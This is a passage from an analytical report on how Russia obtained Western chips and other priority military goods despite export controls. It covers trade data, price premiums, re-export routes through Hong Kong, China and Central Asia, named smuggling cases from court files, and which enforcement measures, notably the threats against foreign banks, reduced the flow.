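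Russia's reported imports have grown in only one tier, computer-controlled machine tools, which arms factories need for precise metalwork. Imports of bearings and optical parts probably fell little, if at all, because Russia bought more from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Kazakhstan and Thailand have since stopped reporting trade data. So although total reported imports are down by half, they include goods that Russia can still buy freely.

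### Integrated circuits

Before the invasion, Russia bought most of its Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Dutch deliveries jumped to $63 million in December 2021, which Risinger and colleagues read as an apparent attempt to stockpile. Other suppliers sold more too. According to Kossek and Stewart, reported exports of these chips to Russia from all countries exceeded $160 million that month, compared with the usual $80 million to $100 million.

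The timing suggests a deliberate build-up, though trade data can't prove who ordered the chips or why. Russia's imports of all priority goods in the last quarter of 2021 exceeded the average of the surrounding months by about $2.1 billion, which is more than two months of normal imports. The extra stock would have helped factories through the spring and summer of 2022, when imports were lowest. A build-up also fits the pre-war dates on most of the missile parts that Conflict Armament Research examined early in the war.

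After the invasion, Dutch sales to Russia stopped and Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of Tier 1 chips. But mirror statistics show that Hong Kong's monthly sales barely matched what the Netherlands alone had supplied. Risinger and colleagues conclude that Russia has not been able to buy Western chips easily through Hong Kong.

Customs records show much higher imports than the exporters' own reports, which imply something like $30 million to $50 million a month. According to Kossek and Stewart, Russia imported $50 million to $150 million of Tier 1 chips a month in early 2020 and 2021. The figure reached almost $300 million in December 2022, settled at about $200 million in the first half of 2023, and was close to $300 million again by December 2023. Nearly all the growth came from Hong Kong and China.

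Other studies of customs records support the higher figures. Bilousova and colleagues counted $2.06 billion of semiconductor imports in the first ten months of 2023, an average of $206 million a month. Egorov and colleagues, who included simpler devices such as diodes and transistors, found that imports had roughly doubled from their 2021 level. However, these studies probably use overlapping copies of the same Russian database, so they are not three independent confirmations.

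The customs records are still the better guide for this period, because a Hong Kong trader who reports selling processors to Russia risks American sanctions, while a Russian importer gains little by inventing a purchase. Russia was therefore very probably spending more on chips in 2023 than before the invasion, but it is less certain that it was getting more of them. Kossek and Stewart found that the weight of Tier 1 imports had fallen slightly while their value rose, which suggests higher prices, a shift to more expensive chips, or both.

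Most of the chips still carried Western brands. Chinese companies' products made up less than 10% of Tier 1 imports, even after growing since 2022. The combined share of Intel, Analog Devices, AMD and Texas Instruments fell from 60.6% in 2022 to 40.5% in 2023, but more importers had also stopped declaring the brand, so the real decline may be smaller. Risinger and Hilgenstock see signs of the same trade in later mirror statistics. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, took over the coalition's sales of processors and, to a greater extent, of goods under the code for miscellaneous integrated circuits. This suggests that the goods are still Western products, shipped by a longer route.

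The chip controls may still have had an effect. Russia was making far more missiles and drones in 2023 than in 2021, so it would have wanted many more chips. Without the controls, it might have bought three or four times as many as it did, or the same number for half the money. Egorov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate this extra demand from the effect of the sanctions, and no other study has done so.

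### Russia hides the records

Russia's imports after 2023 are much harder to measure. *Covering their trail* (2025), by The Insider, an investigative outlet that covers Russia, found that about 180 categories of goods had vanished from Russian customs data for 2025, so the data now show zero imports of them. The missing categories include integrated circuits, routers, navigation devices, radar equipment and machines for making chips.

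The Insider concludes that the customs service no longer saves declarations for these goods in its central database, to protect foreign suppliers from sanctions. Their customs codes all disappeared from the data at the same time, around the end of 2024. Companies that had dealt only in microchips disappeared too, although tax records gave no sign that they had closed or lost much business. If they were declaring the goods under other names, they would still appear in the data as large buyers of something else.

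The change leaves mirror statistics as the only broad source on chip imports, and chips are where those statistics are weakest. The KSE Institute's finding that imports of priority goods were still down by more than half in 2025 may be right, but nobody outside the Russian government can check it against customs records, as Kossek and Stewart did for 2023. The Insider's own figures show no collapse. It put Russia's imports of sanctioned machinery, electronics and metallurgical goods at $22 billion in 2024 and more than $5.7 billion in the first three months of 2025, about the same rate.

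Broader trade figures are inconclusive. Russian officials reported that parallel imports (branded goods that traders bring in without the brand owner's consent) fell by nearly 50% in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). But the government had removed Western cosmetics and perfumes from the list of goods that qualify, and total imports fell by only 2.4%. China's exports of all goods to Russia then grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. It is unclear how much of that growth was in electronics.

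### What Russia pays

The dollar value of Russia's imports can rise even when Russia buys fewer goods, if prices rise enough. Ball bearings, which are on the priority list, are an example. China's bearing exports to Russia were worth 76% more in 2024 than in 2021, but the quantity was 13% lower, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. The average price therefore doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02).

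*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a BOFIT study of the prices other countries charge Russia, found that the price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for a control group. News reports disagree about what that group was. The Moscow Times (2025) described it as similar goods sent to other countries, and Fortune (2025) as sanctioned goods from exporters other than China.

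The Moscow Times' version is more plausible. Korhonen and Simola found that prices to Russia had risen, often drastically, even for goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Turkey's prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55% compared with its other exports. A rise of only 9% across all other suppliers would be hard to reconcile with those findings. If the 9% is instead the increase for China's other customers, the price to Russia rose by about 72% relative to theirs (1.87 divided by 1.09).

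Emlinger and Lefebvre studied a wider range of goods over a slightly shorter period, up to June 2024. They compared the prices that Russia and other buyers paid for the same product from the same country, before and after the invasion. Russia's import prices rose by 13% on average, and by 22% for goods from countries without sanctions. Prices for priority goods from those countries rose by 122%.

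The 122% increase combines two changes. The price that exporters declared when the goods left rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the price Russian importers declared at the border to that export price rose by about 53% (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the first change mainly to sellers who raised their margins once Western competitors had left, because they found no sign that re-exported Western goods were driving it. They attribute the second to transport and insurance. That seems a lot for small, light goods such as chips, and some of it could be the profit of middlemen who issue a new invoice along the way.

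Average prices can hide such increases when buyers change suppliers. In 2021, Russia's imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost on average 78% more than the same types of product from elsewhere. A Russian factory that replaced a German component with a Chinese one might therefore pay more than other buyers of the Chinese component but less than it used to pay the German supplier, probably for a worse product. Such switches may explain why Egorov and colleagues found that the average price of sanctioned goods had not risen faster than that of comparable unsanctioned ones.

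The largest figure comes from Risinger and Hilgenstock, who calculated a premium for each product:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

The premium is how much more Russia pays than other buyers at a given time, so a premium of 100% means that it pays double. In 2025 the premium on priority goods from China was about 300%, meaning that Russia paid four times what China's other customers paid. Part of that gap predates the war, because Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did in 2021. The 87% measures only the change in prices since then.

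Risinger and Hilgenstock also found that Russia's premium on priority goods across all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. China supplies three-quarters of these goods, but the premium on Chinese goods compares Russia's price with what China charges other customers, while the overall premium compares it with the average world price. If China sells a part to other customers for $1, the average world price is $3, and Russia pays China $4, Russia's premium is 300% by the first measure and 33% by the second. Cheaper purchases from other countries lower the overall figure further. For the tier that includes network equipment and passive components, Russia paid its non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price.

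Both premium estimates are rough. Customs codes mix cheap and expensive goods, so Russia may appear to pay a premium when it is buying better goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock had item counts for only about 76% of the trade by value, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how they average prices and treat extreme values. Their series for Chinese goods ends in August 2025. More recent data suggest that the overall premium has declined, but they could not yet explain why.

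The 300% figure is also a poor guide to the mark-up on chips. Tiers 1 and 2, which contain the integrated circuits and much of the other electronics, had the smallest premiums on goods from China, while the premium on machine tools was close to 300%. Russia has few other places to buy machine tools, but many traders compete to sell it small, valuable chips. None of these studies separately measures the mark-up on Western chips that Hong Kong traders resell to Russia. The best clue is that the customs records show a higher value and a slightly lower weight, which would fit a price of about double.

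How much these mark-ups weaken Russia is disputed. Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that sanctions hurt Russia more through higher prices and lower quality than through lost imports. According to The Moscow Times, a Western official told the Financial Times that the mark-ups limit Russia's access to sensitive technology. These claims are easy to believe for machine tools, but the sums for chips are small. At the 2023 rate, Russia was spending about $2.5 billion a year on semiconductors, so even if half of that was mark-up, the extra cost was a little over $1 billion. A government that puts its arms factories first can afford that, as long as traders are still willing to sell.

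## By which routes did the chips reach Russia?

Chips usually pass through several companies between the chipmaker and a Russian arms factory, and the first sales in the chain are often legal. Investigators have reconstructed some of these chains from Russian customs records and American court files. Economists have tried to measure how much trade took each route, but they disagree about how much of it was re-exported Western goods.

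### From the maker to the Russian importer

For example, an American company might design an ordinary microcontroller and have a Taiwanese factory make it. The company sells the chips to an authorised distributor, a wholesaler with a contract to carry its products. At this point the company knows who bought the chips and how many. American law binds the company and, through the foreign direct product rule, still applies to the chips after they are sold, so any later owner needs a US licence to send them to Russia.

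The distributor sells to many kinds of firm, including independent traders who buy parts only to resell them. It knows the trader's name and what the trader says the parts are for. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Red Flags in Real Cases*, a review of American enforcement cases, American exporters must look into warning signs, and a seller that discourages customers from explaining where the goods are going can still be liable. Many buyers also have to sign an end-user statement, in which they give the purpose of the goods and promise to notify the supplier before any re-export.

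A dishonest buyer can lie on that form. In 2015 Vorago Technologies, a Texas company, shipped a $125,000 wafer of radiation-hardened memory chips to a Bulgarian firm called MTIG. During the negotiations Ilias Sabirov had named several uses for the chips, including car engines, although such chips are generally too expensive for that purpose. A Vorago executive later offered to travel to Bulgaria to oversee the assembly. MTIG did not agree to the visit and sent the goods on to Russia.

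The trader then sells to another company, perhaps a shell company. The distributor takes no part in this sale and usually doesn't know about it. American law still applies to the chip, but the two companies may be in a place such as Hong Kong, whose government does not enforce American sanctions. Carnegie Endowment's *Hong Kong's Technology Lifeline to Russia* (2023) quotes a manager at a leading American chip distributor on the small trading companies there: "If you spot one illegal trade, they can just change their name". Riddle's *Putin's Grand Strategy for Sanctions Evasion* describes a few empty Hong Kong offices with hundreds of companies registered at each. Outsiders can't easily find out who owns these companies, because the authorities do not share their register of who controls them with the public.

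A freight forwarder then arranges the transport. It sees the boxes and shipping papers and must follow the customs law of the countries it works in, but it does not need to know who made the goods or who will use them. Since forwarders do not use chips, an order that names one as the final recipient is a warning sign.

Exporters may also understate a shipment's value on the papers, because exports from the United States worth less than $2,500 are generally exempt from electronic filing. Douglas Robertson, an American charged over aircraft electronics bound for Russia, invoiced one repair at $28,769 and then asked whether he could put the value below $2,500 to reduce paperwork. The value on the final shipping label was $2,275.

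The Russian importer often knows the Russian customer and the brand of the chip, and it can enter the brand on the customs declaration. Importing the chip breaks no Russian law. In 2022 one such importer, SMT-iLogic, bought a quarter of its imported semiconductors from Asia Pacific Links, a Hong Kong company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, SMT-iLogic has diverted Western components worth millions of dollars to a manufacturer of Russian military drones.

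Most makers can't track a part beyond the first or second sale. They have a contract with the distributor but none with the companies that buy from it, and each reseller has a commercial reason to keep its customer list private. A chip without a serial number can't be matched to a particular sale either. Conflict Armament Research traced two parts from North Korean missiles only as far as wholesalers in China, two sales after the maker.

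### Two networks in the court files

The network that the US Treasury calls Serniya bought equipment for Russia's defence sector. In December 2022 American prosecutors charged five Russians and two Americans with working for it. According to the Wisconsin Project's summary of the charges, Aleksey Ippolitov received requests from Russian end users and relayed them to Yevgeniy Grinin and Svetlana Skvortsova, who told Boris Livshits what to buy. Livshits ordered it from American companies through shell companies in New York, so a supplier could easily mistake the order for a domestic sale.

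One front company, Strandway LLC, often gave its address as the New Hampshire home of Alexey Brayman. He received the goods there, repackaged them and sent them to Europe. Livshits kept the orders small. When a physics institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences wanted 45 advanced semiconductors in 2019, he argued for buying only five to ten at a time.

The network also had a buyer with better credentials, Nikolaos Bogonikolos, a Greek businessman who ran a group of technology companies and worked as a defence contractor for NATO. After a company in Minnesota refused to sell to Grinin for export to Russia, Grinin told Bogonikolos to order the same items. Bogonikolos added several other items to make the two orders look different, and said the end user was in the Netherlands. American prosecutors charged him in May 2023.

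Vadim Konoshchenok smuggled goods by road on the last leg, from Estonia into Russia. Officers detained him at the border in October 2022 and found 35 types of American semiconductors and other electronic components hidden in his truck, along with thousands of rounds of sniper ammunition.

The other network used Nord-Deutsche Industrieanlagenbau GmbH (NDA), a German company partly owned by Yury Orekhov, a Russian. NDA bought controlled electronics from American companies several times between 2018 and 2020, before the wartime controls existed. Orekhov obtained advanced chips by telling the makers that the chips were for the International Space Station or Roscosmos, Russia's space agency. The story was plausible because American sanctions then made limited exceptions for cooperation in space. In at least one case, however, the item's specifications suited only military aircraft or missiles.

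Other orders named NDA Aerospace, a company in Malaysia, as the intermediary or end user. When American investigators checked its several addresses, they found a sign at only one, an empty room in a strip mall. Orekhov and a colleague were running the company. The network moved money through cryptocurrency, cash deliveries and banks in loosely regulated countries.

The suppliers' checks stopped some of this trade. One supplier held back part of an order meant for a Moscow research institute because nobody had answered its questions about the end use. But other chips got through, and investigators have found some of them in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. Prosecutors charged Orekhov and four other Russians in October 2022.

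Court files probably make this method look more common than it is. American prosecutors are most likely to uncover people who buy from American companies, and many of the goods in these cases were specialised enough to need a licence long before 2022. Risinger and colleagues point out that although export-control evasion has a "spy-like history", Russia needs such large quantities that it depends on ordinary suppliers and distributors in places that do not observe the controls.

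One such supplier was Agu Information Technology, a Hong Kong company founded in April 2022. Between September and December of that year, it shipped advanced Intel chips worth about $18.7 million to Russia without needing to hide them.

### Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong was the world's largest importer of integrated circuits before the war. In 2020 it bought $162 billion worth, about 24% of world trade and more than mainland China. The Carnegie Endowment, citing Free Russia Foundation figures, reports that Hong Kong's chip exports to Russia doubled in 2022 to about $400 million. That is about a quarter of one percent of Hong Kong's 2020 imports, far too little to notice in figures for the coalition's exports to Hong Kong. Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate re-exports to Russia from legitimate trade in Hong Kong, Turkey or the UAE.

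Hong Kong once cooperated closely with American export controls. In 1997, the year Britain returned the city to China, US government auditors praised its help with investigations and seizures. At the time, exporters could send many goods there without the licence they needed for mainland China. The United States withdrew this special treatment in 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. In October 2022 Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, said the city had no legal obligation to enforce "unilateral sanctions".

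The Carnegie Endowment argues that the trade with Russia is therefore a political choice, not just a result of being a busy port. Its best evidence is that Singapore, a similar hub, banned electronics exports to Russia, and its semiconductor exports there fell to a negligible level in 2022.

The comparison with Singapore shows that a trading hub's government can stop direct shipments. But Singapore had less trade to stop, since it sold Russia only about $10.6 million of semiconductors in 2019, and its traders could still sell to buyers in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's traders were also diverting American electronics well before Beijing tightened its control over the city, and some of those parts ended up in roadside bombs in Iraq. Politics explains why Hong Kong's authorities leave the trade alone, but Russian buyers would probably have looked there anyway because so many chips pass through it.

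Mainland China's semiconductor sales to Russia, which included Western brands, grew from $200 million in 2021 to more than $500 million in 2022. The newspaper Nikkei Asia found that exports of American chips to Russia from Hong Kong and the mainland together rose tenfold that year, to about $570 million.

Many of these goods never passed through a coalition country, because Western companies manufacture so much in Asia. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts Russian customs records by trademark instead of country of origin. The records cover imports from outside the customs union from 2016 to 2023, with about 12 million entries for 2022.

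After the sanctions began, direct exports of Western-branded goods to Russia dropped by around 70%. Traders in neutral countries began to take over within two months, and by mid-2023 they handled close to 40% of Russia's imports of Western brands. Almost a quarter of the sanctioned Western-branded imports came by new routes, meaning combinations of brand, product and exporting country that had not appeared in the data before.

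Sales through these traders offset about one-fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial and dual-use goods, and a switch to non-Western brands offset 20% to 40% of the fall in Western-branded imports. Russia seems to have replaced a much larger share of its lost chip imports, given how far chip imports had recovered in the customs records by 2023.

Chupilkin and colleagues also tested whether a company's voluntary withdrawal from Russia affected imports of its products. Imports fell most for brands whose owners had announced a full withdrawal, but the share of neutral intermediaries rose most for those brands too. A chipmaker's decision to stop sales therefore reduces supply, though traders undo part of the effect.

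### Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

Neither Turkey nor the UAE joined the sanctions. The UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia rose sevenfold in 2022, to almost $283 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The UAE's chip exports to Russia rose from $1.6 million to $24.3 million, only about 6% of what Hong Kong sold.

A buyer can switch between such countries quickly. In December 2022 Vasilii Besedin, whom American prosecutors later charged with buying parts for Russian airlines, ordered aircraft brakes from a Florida company for delivery to the Maldives. When he learned that US customs was giving extra scrutiny to shipments to the Maldives, he asked the supplier to send the brakes to Turkey instead. BIS intercepted the shipment.

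*To Comply or Not to Comply* found that domestic firms in neutral countries increased their exports of sanctioned goods, which weakened the sanctions, but that firms with more sales to the sanctioning countries complied more. This suggests that a Turkish manufacturer with German customers is less likely to act as an intermediary than a small trader with no such customers to lose.

### Re-exports or replacements?

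When Turkey exports more electronics to Russia, the goods may be European parts passing through or Turkish products replacing them. Export controls are meant to stop the first kind of trade but can do little about the second. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) tried to tell them apart using annual trade data for 2019 to 2024.

Ito first looked separately at the EU's exports to intermediary countries and those countries' exports to Russia. The EU's direct exports of priority goods to Russia fell by more than 90% relative to its other trade. Its exports of these goods to China rose by about 26% more than expected, but its exports to India and Turkey did not clearly rise more than expected. All three countries, and the states around the Caspian Sea, then sold Russia much more of these goods.

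In the new part of the study, Ito checked, for each six-digit product code, whether a country that imported more of the product from the EU after 2022 also exported more of it to Russia. If European goods were passing through to Russia, the two amounts should rise together.

| Exporter | Rise in exports of priority goods to Russia, relative to other trade | Extra exports to Russia when imports from the EU double |
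|---|---|---|
| China | 74% | 2% |
| India | 388% | 7% |
| Turkey | 300% | 6% |
| Kazakhstan | 77% (with Azerbaijan and Iran) | 2% |

The right-hand column follows from Ito's estimates, which are mostly 0.02 to 0.03 for sanctioned goods as a whole. An estimate of 0.02 means that when imports from the EU grow by 1%, exports to Russia grow by 0.02%. The links are statistically clear but very weak. Ito concludes that Russia mostly found new suppliers and that re-exporting played a smaller part.

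That conclusion is less certain for chips than for machinery. If a Hong Kong trader sells Russia an American chip made in Taiwan, the chip never appears among the EU's exports, and Ito didn't test the link for Hong Kong. Six-digit product codes also don't distinguish re-exported parts from local ones. And because the method relies on the third country's import records, it misses goods shipped there that never arrive.

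Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, put more weight on evasion. They found that after the war began, the likelihood that a country friendly to Russia would export a given military product there rose by 20 percentage points relative to neutral countries. Western allies' exports of military goods to the friendly countries also rose.

This result is compatible with Ito's because it measures how often sales took place, not how large they were. Trade on both halves of the route could also have grown without the same goods travelling the whole way. Russian customs records provide stronger evidence. *Escaping Protectionism*, by the same three economists and another co-author, uses these records to document substantial imports of goods from sanctioning countries through intermediary hubs.

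### The customs union

Goods can move with few checks between Russia and the other members of its customs union. One of them, Belarus, was also under sanctions, but European exports to the other three (Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan) rose sharply soon after the invasion.

*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) tested whether this was ordinary growth. It made three comparisons at once, using monthly EU and UK exports by six-digit product code: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and other goods, and exports to the three countries and to the rest of the world. General growth in the Kyrgyz economy would raise imports of all kinds, and a worldwide rise in demand for pumps would raise pump exports to all countries, so neither would distort the result.

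By the end of 2022, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries had risen 30% more than exports of other goods. The new routes took two to four months to develop. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) added data for 2023 and put the extra rise at about 25% to 45%, depending on the type of good. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their exports of other goods.

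The extra trade was smaller in products that buyers usually pay for with letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment. Banks on both sides must check the customer before they issue or confirm one.

### Goods that never arrived

Many of the shipments never reached the customs union's smaller members. A European exporter could declare engine parts as bound for Kyrgyzstan and send them overland through Russia, where a buyer unloaded them. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for such diversions by comparing what European countries recorded as exports with what the three countries recorded as imports of the same products. Before the war the two figures were nearly equal. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In each of those years, more than $2 billion of goods recorded as exports did not appear in the import records.

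For one group of engine parts, recorded imports were 95% of recorded exports in 2021 and 17% in 2022. The gap was wider for sanctioned goods than for others. A general decline in record-keeping would not explain this difference. EU trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union, showed no similar change. Neutral countries that border the union showed a much smaller change, plausibly because officers at the union's outer border record whether goods leave.

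About 50% to 60% of the suspicious trade through the three countries was probably lost in transit. This method saves the cost of driving the goods to Central Asia and back. After the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, losses of those goods declined relative to losses of other goods but did not stop.

### Goods under a similar code

An exporter can also describe a sanctioned product as a similar, exempt one. For example, the EU banned exports of non-medical X-ray equipment to Russia, but not of dental X-ray machines, which have a neighbouring customs code. Chupilkin and colleagues identified 1,379 exempt codes next to sanctioned ones. European exporters became more likely to sell goods under these codes to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

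Some of those declarations may have been false, but Russian buyers also had a reason to order real dental machines through a neighbouring country. Direct sales of the same exempt goods to Russia had fallen too, perhaps because exporters found the rules too confusing or left the market. The economists concluded that false product codes mattered little overall.

Declaring goods under a false tariff code is even less useful for chips than for X-ray machines. In May 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to three whole chapters of the tariff, which cover electronics, instruments and advanced fibres. To make a processor appear exempt, a trader would have to declare it as a quite different kind of product.

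### How much did the customs union matter?

In July 2026, Risinger and Hilgenstock reported little evidence that coalition countries had diverted priority goods through the customs union at scale. This finding conflicts less with the earlier papers than it seems to. Chupilkin and colleagues estimated that Western exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by about $5 billion over the wartime months of 2022 and 2023, which was less than 10% of the fall in direct European exports of such goods to Russia.

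Products varied widely around this average. For more than 450 product codes, the extra exports to the three countries equalled over half of what Russia had lost directly. For portable computers, they exceeded the whole loss. The other examples include printers, porcelain tableware and car parts, but no chips.

Among priority goods, Risinger and Hilgenstock found the clearest diversion in network routing equipment, which most often went to Kazakhstan. Sweden, the United States and Latvia accounted for most of the increase in exports. Exports from the Netherlands, which had been Russia's main supplier of this equipment, did not shift this way. In the tracker's first edition, Risinger and colleagues found that the countries most likely to redirect priority goods to the customs union were generally those near Russia whose exporters had relied most on the Russian market, such as the Baltic states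 and Finland.

The tracker's test for diversion covers only coalition countries' exports to the union, so it would miss Western chips that a Chinese or Turkish trader sends to Kazakhstan. China's exports of dual-use goods to the three countries did rise faster than its exports of other goods. Flows of "some" priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025, according to a report by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington organisation, described in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting*. Trade through China or Turkey might account for that increase.

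The customs union was probably a minor route for chips but an important one for some European equipment and consumer electronics. Hong Kong mattered far more for processors and other integrated circuits. Still, in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, two of the union's members, the extra trade from advanced economies was equivalent to 8% to 11% of GDP in 2022, which gave both governments a strong reason not to look closely at where the goods went.

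## Which enforcement measures reduced the flow to Russia?

The clearest falls in trade came after American threats against foreign banks. Other measures closed particular channels and probably raised Russia's costs, but it is hard to show that they reduced the total flow. Governments used several measures at once, so a drop that followed one may have been due to another. The effect of the bank threats is also hard to measure, because the United States first made them in December 2023 and detailed Russian customs records become incomplete after that year.

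### Priority codes and warnings to exporters

The Common High Priority list works only if banks, customs officers and exporters act on it. To help them, BIS and the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit issued three joint notices between June 2022 and November 2023 on how to spot evasion.

Russia's recorded chip imports grew during 2023 despite the list, though they might have grown faster without it. Comparing listed goods with unlisted ones can't show whether the list slowed imports, because governments listed the goods that Russia wanted most.

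The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected export figures from four American chipmakers for *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Together, AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments nearly doubled the number of chips they exported to Armenia, Finland, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey between 2021 and 2022. The total fell in 2023, as officials issued more guidance, but exports to Turkey kept rising. Exports to Armenia were still nearly 12 times their 2021 level, and exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times theirs, which suggests that the companies had sold very little in Kazakhstan before.

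Giving chipmakers company names had a more direct result than giving them product codes. In early 2024 BIS sent each of the four chipmakers customs data and asked them to compare it with their sales records. All four found companies in their distribution chains that might be diverting chips to Russia, and took steps to end those sales. AMD then ran its own search with commercial risk software and found 11 more such companies. The effect on Russia's total supply is unknown, because a blocked buyer can look for another seller.

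### Blacklisting traders

Most distributors will stop supplying a trader that BIS puts on the Entity List, but the trader's owner can then register a new company. Feldstein and Brauer (2024) report in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* that BIS has admitted it cannot keep up with new shell companies. BIS analysts were tracking violators mainly with Google searches and Excel spreadsheets.

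There is no good estimate of how long it takes to set up a replacement company. Agu Information Technology, a Hong Kong supplier, was shipping Intel chips to Russia within five months of its founding. An owner who already had a spare company registered would need less time.

Governments can be slow to impose sanctions. In February 2023 a South Korean company sold $29 million of chipmaking equipment to Enkor, a Russian firm. A Chinese-owned company did another $30 million of business with Enkor before the United States sanctioned it. Chris Miller, a researcher on semiconductor policy, found these deals in Russian customs data, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia*. Miller recommends new sanctions as often as every month or two, because Russian buyers lose time and money whenever they have to find another supplier. Miller said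 the restrictions had already forced Russia to pay almost double for some chips.

A blacklist can also make sellers less careful. RUSI's *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia's Silicon Lifeline?* points out that some exporters may assume any customer who isn't on the list is safe, and a new shell company won't be on it. In June 2024 BIS tried to deal with this problem by listing eight addresses in Hong Kong. Exporters now need a licence to supply any company registered at one of them, whatever its name. To avoid the restriction, the owner of a shell company must change its address as well as its name, which is inconvenient but not very expensive.

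Blacklisting can reduce supply only if governments list traders faster than new ones appear. Russia's recorded chip imports were rising in 2023, so governments were evidently not listing traders fast enough.

### The threat to foreign banks

In December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which put pressure on the traders' banks by authorising secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military-industrial complex. The Treasury can cut these banks off from the accounts at American banks that they need for most dollar payments. In June 2024, the Treasury widened its definition of the military-industrial complex to include everyone whose assets it had frozen under its main Russia sanctions, which made many more payments risky for foreign banks.

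A shell company has little to lose, and its owner can replace it. A bank can't reopen under a new name, and it has thousands of other customers who need dollars, so it has good reason to refuse a small amount of Russian business even if the risk of punishment is low.

Sanctions specialists think the threat worked. Ribakova (2025) told a US congressional commission that it had significantly hindered trade transactions between China and Russia. *A game of cat and mouse*, from the Warsaw think tank OSW, rates financial restrictions as the most effective measures so far and urges more secondary sanctions. Both are informed judgements rather than measurements of how much trade stopped.

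### India in the summer of 2024

The most dramatic example is India's trade in Tier 3.A goods, which include power converters, transistors, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Risinger and Hilgenstock traced this trade through India's reported exports.

| Period | India's Tier 3.A exports to Russia | US action |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2023 | $1–10 million | Executive Order 14114 in December |
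| June 2024 | $69 million | Wider definition of the military-industrial complex |
| July 2024 | | Reported letter to Indian banks |
| August 2024 | $137 million | |
| September 2024 | $7 million | |

India was a minor supplier in 2023, but by August 2024 it was second only to China, and it sold Russia more of these goods that month than in all of 2023. In July, Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, had reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter with a thinly veiled threat against banks that handled payments for sensitive goods going to Russia. In September, India's exports of these goods to Russia were 95% lower than in August and back within their 2023 range.

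Risinger and Hilgenstock think this illustrates the power of secondary sanctions. The size and speed of the fall support their view, since ordinary demand for electronic parts rarely disappears in a month. Their view also fits the target of the threat, which was the banks through which Indian exporters got paid.

However, exports in August, after the letter, were twice as high as in June. Buyers may have already paid for some of the August goods, or traders may have hurried to ship before their banks stopped cooperating. But a few large orders that happened to end in August would have produced the same figures. Risinger and Hilgenstock also give some weight to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their growing trade.

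Some of the trade may also have been hidden. The figures come from what Indian exporters declared, and a frightened exporter could have kept selling to Russia while declaring Dubai as the destination.

Malaysia's exports of priority goods to Russia followed a similar path. They peaked at $20 million, also in August 2024, and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The letter to Indian banks can't explain this decline. The wider American threat might explain both declines, as might a change in Russian buying. The Malaysian case therefore makes it more likely that general pressure contributed, but less certain that the letter was decisive.

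The American threat was probably the main cause of the fall in India's exports. But the route it closed was only months old and carried a tier of goods that contains no integrated circuits, and China's sales were far larger.

### Why didn't Chinese prices jump?

Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia pays for priority goods from China did not rise immediately after the executive order, whether they compared Russia's price with what China's other customers paid or with the world price. If Chinese banks had suddenly refused Russian payments, the premium should have risen, because the exporters who could still get paid could have charged more. The premium had already doubled in 2023, before the order, and it kept growing as the war went on.

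The result makes a sudden, severe shock to Chinese supply unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the order had no effect. The data record the price the Chinese exporter declared, so they would exclude any commission the Russian buyer paid separately to a payment agent. A bank's refusal might also stop some sales without changing the price of the rest. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim to have identified why the premium changes.

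Banks may also have waited to see whether the United States was serious. The letter to India came seven months after the order and was addressed to the banks concerned. A direct warning to banks with a lot to lose may have worked where a general threat had not, which would fit both the Indian figures and the Chinese prices. If so, the Indian result is a poor guide to China, whose government has far more means to protect its banks and retaliate.

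There is stronger statistical evidence that threats deter exporters in the coalition countries themselves. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin et al., 2025) used Russian customs records to study sanctions that took effect after April 2022. It compared trade that was about to be sanctioned with other trade, controlling for monthly changes that affected an entire exporting country or product. Trade that governments later banned began to fall many months before the bans.

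Some trade fell even though it stayed legal. For example, if Japan had banned exports of a pump that Switzerland still allowed, a Swiss exporter might expect a Swiss ban to follow. Such sales fell less than sales that governments eventually banned. The economists estimate that the later sanctions and the threat of more reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion in 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half of its 2021 imports. About two-thirds of that reduction was in trade that was never sanctioned.

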